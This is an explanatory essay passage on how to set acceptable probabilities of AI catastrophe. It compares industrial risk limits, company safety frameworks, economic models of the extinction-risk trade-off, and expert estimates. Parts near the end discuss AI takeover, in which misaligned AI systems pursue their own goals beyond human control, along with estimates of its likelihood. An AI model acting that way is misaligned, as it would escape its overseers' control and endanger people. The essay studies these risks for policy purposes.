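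Deciding by catastrophe probabilities becomes more dangerous when a government multiplies the probability by the harm, because the policy then depends on a figure that nobody can check. A 1% chance of killing everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 800,000.

Their objection is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a government in a liberal democracy must justify restricting people's freedom with more than a belief that reasonable people can reject. A company that loses the right to publish its model deserves an explanation, and a forecast of 3% does not provide one. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk.

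Russell instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that its system is safe enough before release. British law on dangerous workplaces similarly requires the operator to justify leaving out a safety measure. The two sides could agree that estimates of AI risk are poor and still disagree about what should happen next, because they disagree about whether AI is already the kind of hazard its operator must answer for.

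Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy should also do some good if the risk is high.

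Another commenter objected that a probability of doom doesn't specify what people do to prevent it. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it.

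A chemical plant's risk also depends on its operator's choices, so engineers estimate it for a stated design with stated safeguards. An AI estimate could state its conditions too. "10% by 2100 if companies continue as they are" is still a guess, but a regulator could compare it with a guess that assumes stricter rules.

### Laws and frameworks that leave the probability blank

Lawmakers and companies have mostly avoided the dispute by describing harms without setting a limit on their probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

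| Rule | Date of the text | Size of harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | No figure | No figure |
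| OpenAI | 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI (misuse only) | 2025 | Over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No figure | None |

New York's legislature first passed its law with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's definition when it amended the law. The EU Code lets companies express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code's example of a numerical estimate uses the placeholders "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage". Signatories must keep a safety margin below their limits to allow for testing errors and failed safeguards, but they choose the limits themselves.

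California's floor is close in size to HSE's criterion for a single industrial site, which is 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, but it also counts injuries and sets no frequency. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, so the law enforces whatever limit the company has set, provided the framework is clear enough to establish a violation.

Anthropic has moved further from numbers for harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026, still listed as current that December) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic covers the statutory definitions in separate documents. One of the policy's capability thresholds does refer to a known disaster, as it concerns help with new chemical or biological weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

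The policy's numbers for capability are much more exact. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. There is no comparable figure for the chance that such a model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its main conclusions in words, for example that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

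SaferAI's researchers graded 12 company frameworks in December 2025. Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes Meta's lead mainly to its descriptions of the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from online fraud. No company explained how it had set a tolerance. Google DeepMind said it had no acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models because its thresholds for those risks were exploratory.

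The companies also gave few measurable targets for safeguards. For instance, no company stated what share of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions it would allow to succeed. Such targets would be useful even to people who distrust catastrophe probabilities, because testers can count successful attempts.

The grades measure how closely the frameworks follow SaferAI's own model of risk management, which starts with setting a risk tolerance. Somebody who thinks the probabilities are meaningless would not mind a low mark for omitting them. SaferAI also helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. But the frameworks did poorly on much else, with a median score of 18% over all 65 criteria, and a framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored only 54%.

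### Baselines that move

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set out the baselines that its members use when they judge marginal risk:

| Developer | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world in 2023, for risk before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | What existing tools, including other frontier models, already make possible |
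| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | Its own standards, which it may relax if a competitor releases a similar system without comparable safeguards |
| Google | Partly whether other developers adopt similar protections |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose two companies build Model B from the earlier example, and the first releases it without safeguards. Each model adds the same large risk compared with the world in 2023, but the second adds almost nothing to what is already available, so its developer could release it without safeguards too. OpenAI's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to confirm that relaxing its standards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

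The forum defends moving baselines, arguing that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on, but it admits that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues add that developers share no baseline and that comparison with competitors may speed up this accumulation while giving a false sense of safety. They classify this as a failure to apply established ideas, since risk management already has the concept of residual risk. They are also wary of numerical scores, because a precise figure can hide uncertainty.

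Competition can change a developer's commitments, as Anthropic's policy shows. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally set out the safeguards it would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It gave up this approach in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

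Some rules make it harder for a developer to rely quietly on the argument that its models add little risk. Anthropic has committed to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk from all developers' models. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules cover who decides and what they disclose, but they set no upper limit on the total risk.

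### A capability threshold also accepts a risk

Supporters of numerical limits reply that a company can't avoid choosing a level of risk by declining to state one. Koessler and colleagues themselves note that anyone who decides to train or release a model accepts some risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. A company that set its capability threshold just above Model A would accept the risk that Model A adds, whether or not anyone had calculated it. That risk is 1 in 250,000 a year if two groups attempt an attack, and 1 in 25,000 if 20 do.

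The reply also applies to governments, since one that follows Narayanan and Kapoor and leaves AI development unrestricted accepts whatever risk that involves. They could answer that governments also accept unknown risks from pandemics and wars without estimating their probability, and that an invented figure would not better inform the choice. The strength of this answer depends on how inaccurate the estimates are. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still rule out a risk a thousand times above a limit, but one that could be wrong by a factor of a million can't rule out much.

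Even without numbers, companies have to weigh the risk against something. Under its current policy, Anthropic must explain in each risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which it can't do without some view of how large both are.

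## The case that the limit should depend on the benefits

If a company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, the risk it may take presumably depends on the model. If two systems carried the same chance of disaster, but one was useful only for office work and the other could cure cancer, many people would allow only the second. Under a fixed ceiling like Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, either both would be allowed or neither would. HSE's utility criterion weighs costs against benefits, but only for risks below a ceiling that doesn't depend on the benefits. Some economists and philosophers think the ceiling itself should depend on them.

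### Deaths per billion dollars at sea

Shipping has a limit of this kind. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes safety rules for ships, uses a method called Formal Safety Assessment. Britain proposed it in 1993 and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). In 2000, Norway had already proposed limits on societal risk based on the money a ship earns. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, explained the method and updated its numbers:

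1. Divide the deaths in a comparable industry by its revenue. In 2012, airlines had 414 deaths and about $560 billion in passenger revenue, or 0.73 deaths per billion dollars.
2. Multiply by the ship's yearly ticket revenue. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million, which allows it 0.037 expected deaths a year.
3. Turn this into a line on an F-N graph with a slope of −1, so that the area under the line equals the expected deaths. Here the line is F = 0.005/N.
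4. Put the limit line ten times higher and the line for negligible risk ten times lower.

The space between the two lines is an ALARP band. In general form, the upper line is

F = 0.00005 × P / N

where P is the number of passengers, which stands in for the ship's economic value. For the ferry this gives 0.05/N, five times more lenient than HSE's line for a chemical site. For a cruise ship with 4,622 passengers, Spouge and Skjong calculate 0.18/N, and for a ferry with 282 passengers 0.016/N, so the cruise ship may have an accident with 100 deaths about eleven times as often.

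Revenue is an awkward measure of benefit because higher fares raise the number of deaths a ship is allowed. Norway's original calculation used airline data from the early 1990s, when there were 5.1 deaths per billion dollars of revenue. By 2012 that rate had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level, but the estimated ticket revenue per ferry passenger was six times higher, so the limit for each passenger hardly changed. Spouge and Skjong want engineers to use the lines as guidelines, not rigid rules.

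The method is surprisingly strict when applied to AI. A company with $100 billion in yearly revenue would be allowed 73 expected deaths a year. If human extinction were the only possible accident, that would equal a 1 in 110 million chance of extinction a year, almost exactly Russell's ceiling. The method's upper limit would allow 1 in 11 million. The forecasts behind Noetel's comparison with flying imply about 600,000 expected deaths a year. Even at the upper limit, justifying that many would take $82 trillion a year in AI revenue, most of what the world now produces.

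### How much extinction risk growth could buy

Revenue counts only what customers pay, and leaves out most of what a much richer or longer life would be worth to them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to include that value in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where he asks when a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone.

In his first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, another year of AI costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and gains 10%, so society should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should never start.

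People value a year of life more highly as they get richer, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing people get from a level of consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no upper limit. With γ above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū.

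With a 1% yearly risk and log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, so these results illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts.

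In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts the AI, instead of facing a risk every year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
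|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The case of γ = 2 shows why infinite wealth adds so little. If consumption today is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. If AI raised growth only to 3%, the break-even risk given by the same formula falls to 1.5%.

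Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does.

Jones's model includes people who are not yet born, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the break-even risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When he lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the break-even risk for γ = 3 and infinite consumption falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. That is close to the 0.75% that Britain's individual limit for the public allows over 75 years. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91%. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population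 grows faster for ever, and the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. Jones shows that the effect also holds in a simpler model with a fixed number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

In the model, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and accounting for this would lower all the figures. He leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer.

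### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to make extinction from AI a subject of academic study. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers how long to wait before building superintelligence and argues that even high risks may be worth taking. He rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

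His simplest calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Only people who are alive now count, and only the length of their lives.
- Without superintelligence, they live for another 40 years on average.
- If superintelligence succeeds, it cures ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That means 1,400 more years on average.
- If it fails, everyone dies at once.

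If x is the chance of failure, launching superintelligence then lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the third assumption. If medicine added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the chance of failure by a constant share each year, while people go on dying of other causes. His formula for the best launch date can be rearranged to give the risk at which waiting should end:

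x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety research | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

Today's risk affects how long to wait but not the risk level at which to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the wait is about two and a half years. The table partly supports the objection that delay could secure the same benefit at lower risk, because when research is fast, even 1,400 years of life don't justify a risk above a few per cent.

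The death rate of 2.5% also overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion people. His rate is higher because he spreads everyone's death evenly over time, although most people now alive have decades left. With 0.8% in the formula, the limit falls from 19% to about 6% if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, and from 3.4% to 1% if research halves the risk every year. Over a long wait, these limits would rise again as the present population aged.

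Other economic modelling supports some delay. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to Jones's model, and a correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden cases where the best pause is longer than zero. Bostrom himself expects research to be most productive just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years.

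He warns that a pause could also make things worse. Development might continue in secret or move to the military. Computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The formula omits these risks, as well as the benefits of a pause beyond safety research, such as time for governments to prepare.

### Patients who have not agreed

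Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, objects that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. Any sane passenger would decline, and AI companies don't even ask for consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for the chance of living to 1,000, a guess about public opinion that surveys can test.

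The taxi example, in which passengers gain five minutes, leaves out the centuries that Bostrom's patients gain, which he considers most important. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he answered that a patient who makes the final decision still needs somebody to work out the odds. His answer supports doing the calculation, but a regulator who adopted the result as a limit would be deciding for the patients.

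The acceptable risk also differs from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years. Somebody with 5 years left would gain expected years of life from a launch if the risk of dying were below 80%, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if it were below 22%. A single launch exposes both to the same risk. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, and he adds that a government that prioritizes the worst off should launch earlier still. Jones similarly finds that poorer people should accept more risk for growth.

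Future generations can't consent either, and Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. Häggström finds this striking in someone whose earlier work gave enormous weight to people in the distant future. A commenter in the same online discussion pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every past generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse excluding future generations as a complete moral view, but studies it as one part of a more complex one. Another commenter defended the exclusion, arguing that people's spending, politics and falling birth rates show that they care mainly about the living.

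If what matters is that humanity survives, including future generations, the only harm from waiting a year is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity in that year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against this background risk. If the background risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and research reduced AI risk by 10% a year, society should wait until AI risk had fallen to about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's version. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept more.

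### What the limit would look like in print

Google's AI principles of 2018 contained a limit of this type in words. As Koessler and colleagues note, the company promised to go ahead with a technology that posed a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. They call this a very vague risk threshold. The three methods above would give a regulator something more exact:

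| Basis | Possible wording | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as at sea | A company's models may cause at most 7 expected deaths a year per billion dollars of revenue | The company's revenue |
| Growth and lifespan (Jones, γ = 2) | The chance of extinction must be below 5%, or below 29% if the system will double life expectancy | The system's effects on growth and medicine |
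| Timing (Bostrom) | The chance of extinction must be below 19% while research reduces it by 10% a year, or below 3.4% while research halves it | The speed of safety research |

All three also require an estimate of the risk. The second gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits, since promising to double lifespans would raise their limit nearly sixfold. A regulator could refuse to count medical benefits until somebody had demonstrated them, but the most valuable ones would probably come only after launch.

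Benefits have a smaller role in an ALARP band. A chemical plant's limit does not rise when its profits double, though a ship's limit does rise when it carries twice as many passengers. An operator inside the band must also keep reducing the risk. Jones's figures don't include this requirement. They are break-even points, at which society is as well off as it would be without AI, so a developer that took the full 4.9% risk would use up the benefit.

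Bostrom's timing rule is closer to ALARP, because it continues to reduce the risk until another year of waiting would lose more life than it saves. But it has no factor for gross disproportion. With HSE's factor of 10, waiting would end at a risk of 2.3% instead of 19%. HSE applies that factor when it weighs an operator's money against other people's lives. The factor is harder to justify for a delay, which also leads to deaths.

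## Are AI estimates the same kind of number as accident frequencies?

Applying a risk limit requires an estimate of the risk, whether the limit is fixed or rises with the benefits. Engineers can build their estimates from counts of gauge and valve failures, but AI researchers mostly have no such counts.

### One tank fire in 100,000 years

Suppose a fuel tank catches fire only after four things go wrong. The level gauge sticks once in ten years. The operators then miss the rising level one time in ten, the automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, and the spilled fuel ignites one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one fire in 100,000 years.

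Fires are too rare to check that figure directly, but engineers can use near misses to correct it. A company with 500 such tanks should record about 500 stuck gauges in ten years, and about 50 cases in which the operators missed the rising level and the shut-off worked. If it records 200 such cases, the operators are missing the level four times as often as the engineers assumed, and the estimated risk rises to one fire in 25,000 years.

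Engineers' estimates can be badly wrong when failures share a cause. If the neglect that jams the gauge also disables the shut-off one time in ten, fires are about eleven times more frequent than they would be if the two failed independently. An estimate for a plant can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and HSE allowed for an error of that size in its 1988 figure for reactors.

### Researchers' answers and the wording of the question

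Most AI catastrophe estimates come from asking people. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those they invited. They describe the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

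| Cause and period in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no end date | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems, no end date | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. Limiting the period to a century didn't change the median, although it excludes all later risk. A minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which raised the averages to between 14% and 19%. A regulator who used the average would therefore start from a risk two or three times higher than one who used the median.

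The same survey had a bigger inconsistency. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked, unlike a count of how often a gauge sticks. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Karger and colleagues, reports asking members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when people gave percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. These people were not AI specialists, and the examples may have lowered their answers. Still, the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is larger than the gap between Britain's limit for the public and Russell's ceiling.

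### Superforecasters, specialists and sceptics

Karger and colleagues collected those answers alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other fields. They forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their answers. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

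The persuasion mostly failed. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The comparison with flying uses these figures.

FRI then had a smaller group, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, spend eight weeks working through their disagreement, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Participants estimated the probability, by 2100, of extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the medians remained more than a hundredfold apart.

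Part of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, the sceptics estimated 30% and the worried group 40%. Industrial limits are yearly, so it matters for setting a limit if one group expects the same disaster centuries later than the other.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is more sceptical still and has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. Spread over a century, that is less than 1 in a million a year, which is within HSE's broadly acceptable band. A regulator who averaged LeCun's figure with 10% would get about 5%, almost the same as if he had answered zero. A geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, would give about 0.3%.

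The choice of average matters here because the experts disagree about how the world works, and counting past events cannot settle who is right.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the expert study that MIT summarised. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

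Experts rated only the kinds of AI risk that they had relevant knowledge of. For each one they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this twice. The first time they assumed that governments and companies would carry on as before, and the second time that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks:

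| Risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with them.

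The scale covered ten areas of harm, and experts could call an outcome catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. These figures are therefore not chances of mass death. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophe, and few people would expect most of that chance to involve mass death. The death and financial thresholds also aren't equivalent. At Britain's value of £2 million per death prevented, preventing a million deaths would be worth £2 trillion, more than twenty times the financial threshold.

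Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If an expert added up losses over five years, a risk that now costs $10 billion a year would only have to double to count as a "catastrophe".

According to MIT's summary, most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. That is certainly right for a million deaths. That chance is equivalent to 2.1% a year, and HSE regards 50 deaths at one site as intolerable at a hundredth of that frequency. But HSE's criterion doesn't cover a $100 billion loss that kills nobody.

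The 18 figures also can't be combined into one. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a joint probability, because they never asked for one and the outcomes are probably correlated.

The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the panel's average might change if similar experts had answered instead. It would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake. The error range on an engineering estimate looks similar but describes uncertainty about how often something happens. An engineer who counts 500 stuck gauges, for example, would have an interval of about 456 to 544, which reflects uncertainty about the rate at which gauges stick. Saeri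 and colleagues call their own figures "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The panel may have leaned towards high numbers. People could nominate themselves, and of the 826 experts the organisers invited by email or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. People who take part in a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and specialists may be especially concerned about their own subject.

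The 2022 tournament gives a rough check on the panel's estimates. According to Saeri and colleagues, comparable tournament forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's highest figure is about 60 times the upper end of that range. Part of the gap comes from the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which was about 800 million deaths.

If a study like this asked experts about deaths alone, it could produce something close to an F-N curve. The scale's second-highest level runs from 100 deaths to a million, so the answers would give two points on the graph, at 100 and at a million. More levels would give more points. These would still be credences, but a regulator could draw a limit line on the same axes.

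### Hubinger's and Christiano's figures

Individual researchers' estimates get more attention than surveys. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger's figure has a period and a number of deaths, so it is one of the few that convert directly into an individual risk:

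1. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or 1.05% a year.
2. Extinction kills everyone, so this is also each person's yearly risk of death.
3. Britain's limit for the public is 0.01% a year. Hubinger's figure is 105 times higher.
4. The broadly acceptable level is 0.0001% a year. Hubinger's figure is about 10,000 times higher.

Since Hubinger said "more than 10%", these multiples are minimums. The risk is also ten times the limit for workers, who at least are paid to take it.

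Assuming a constant rate is the weakest step. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Hubinger described current risks as low. If the risk were negligible for three years and constant for the next seven, it would be 1.5% a year in those seven, or 150 times the limit. Maxwell also makes the figure conditional on proper safeguards being missing. This is like estimating a plant's risk with the shut-off disconnected, and HSE would want the figure with it connected.

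Even so, Hubinger's estimate is far above the British limit. The risk would meet the limit only if the true chance were at most 0.1% in ten years, a hundredth of the estimate. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study think the chance is lower than that.

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Headlines report both his estimate and Hubinger's as 10%, but a 10% chance in one year is about ten times Hubinger's yearly rate.

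A takeover might kill everyone, some people or no one. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defined a takeover in a lecture a week earlier as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them couldn't. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and considered a takeover terrible even if they didn't. If a takeover killed a tenth of humanity on average, a 10% yearly risk of one would give each person a 1% yearly risk of death, about the same as Hubinger's figure. If it killed half, the risk would be 5% a year. Christiano didn't estimate the share of people who would die, so his figure sets only an upper bound on individual risk.

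He did make one statement about deaths, telling an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer kills about one Canadian in four, so this would be true of a typical listener only if the chance of being killed by AI were above about one in five. Christiano also described a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. If they do, and counting only those three years, both statements can be true only if a takeover would kill at least two people in five.

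Christiano's published figures also changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Event | Figure | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three | 4%, then about 6% |
| 9 November | Takeover, if companies go as fast as possible | "Coin flip" within three years | 21% |
| 16 November | Takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% in the next year | Roughly 10% |

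Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reports the September figures and adds that Christiano called them subjective judgments, not the output of a precise model. The rise from 4% to 10% may be smaller than it looks, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale.

If his view did change, he had reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. A credence should change in response to news like that. But a gauge's failure rate, averaged over 500 tanks, hardly changes in two months, so an engineer can base a ten-year maintenance plan on it.

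Other estimates cover even broader events. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave "maybe 20%" for the chance that within a year, AI misalignment stops people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement, war or a released bioweapon. Dellinger notes that some of these researchers work for non-profits that raise money, and that urgency helps with fundraising. The companies that make their own estimates have the opposite incentive, because they earn money from their products.

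Put side by side at constant rates, the estimates look like this:

| Who | Event | Stated chance | Chance per year | Individual risk against the British limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.4% by 2100 | 1 in 18,700 | About half |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,460 | 4 times |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | Up to 5 times |
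| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | At least 105 times |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover | About 10% in one year | 1 in 10 | Up to about 1,000 times |

The three estimates for extinction alone differ by a factor of about 200. Some of that spread reflects AI's rapid progress between 2022 and 2026, when the estimates were made, rather than disagreement. Even so, they range from below the British limit to far above it.

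### How the forecasters have done so far

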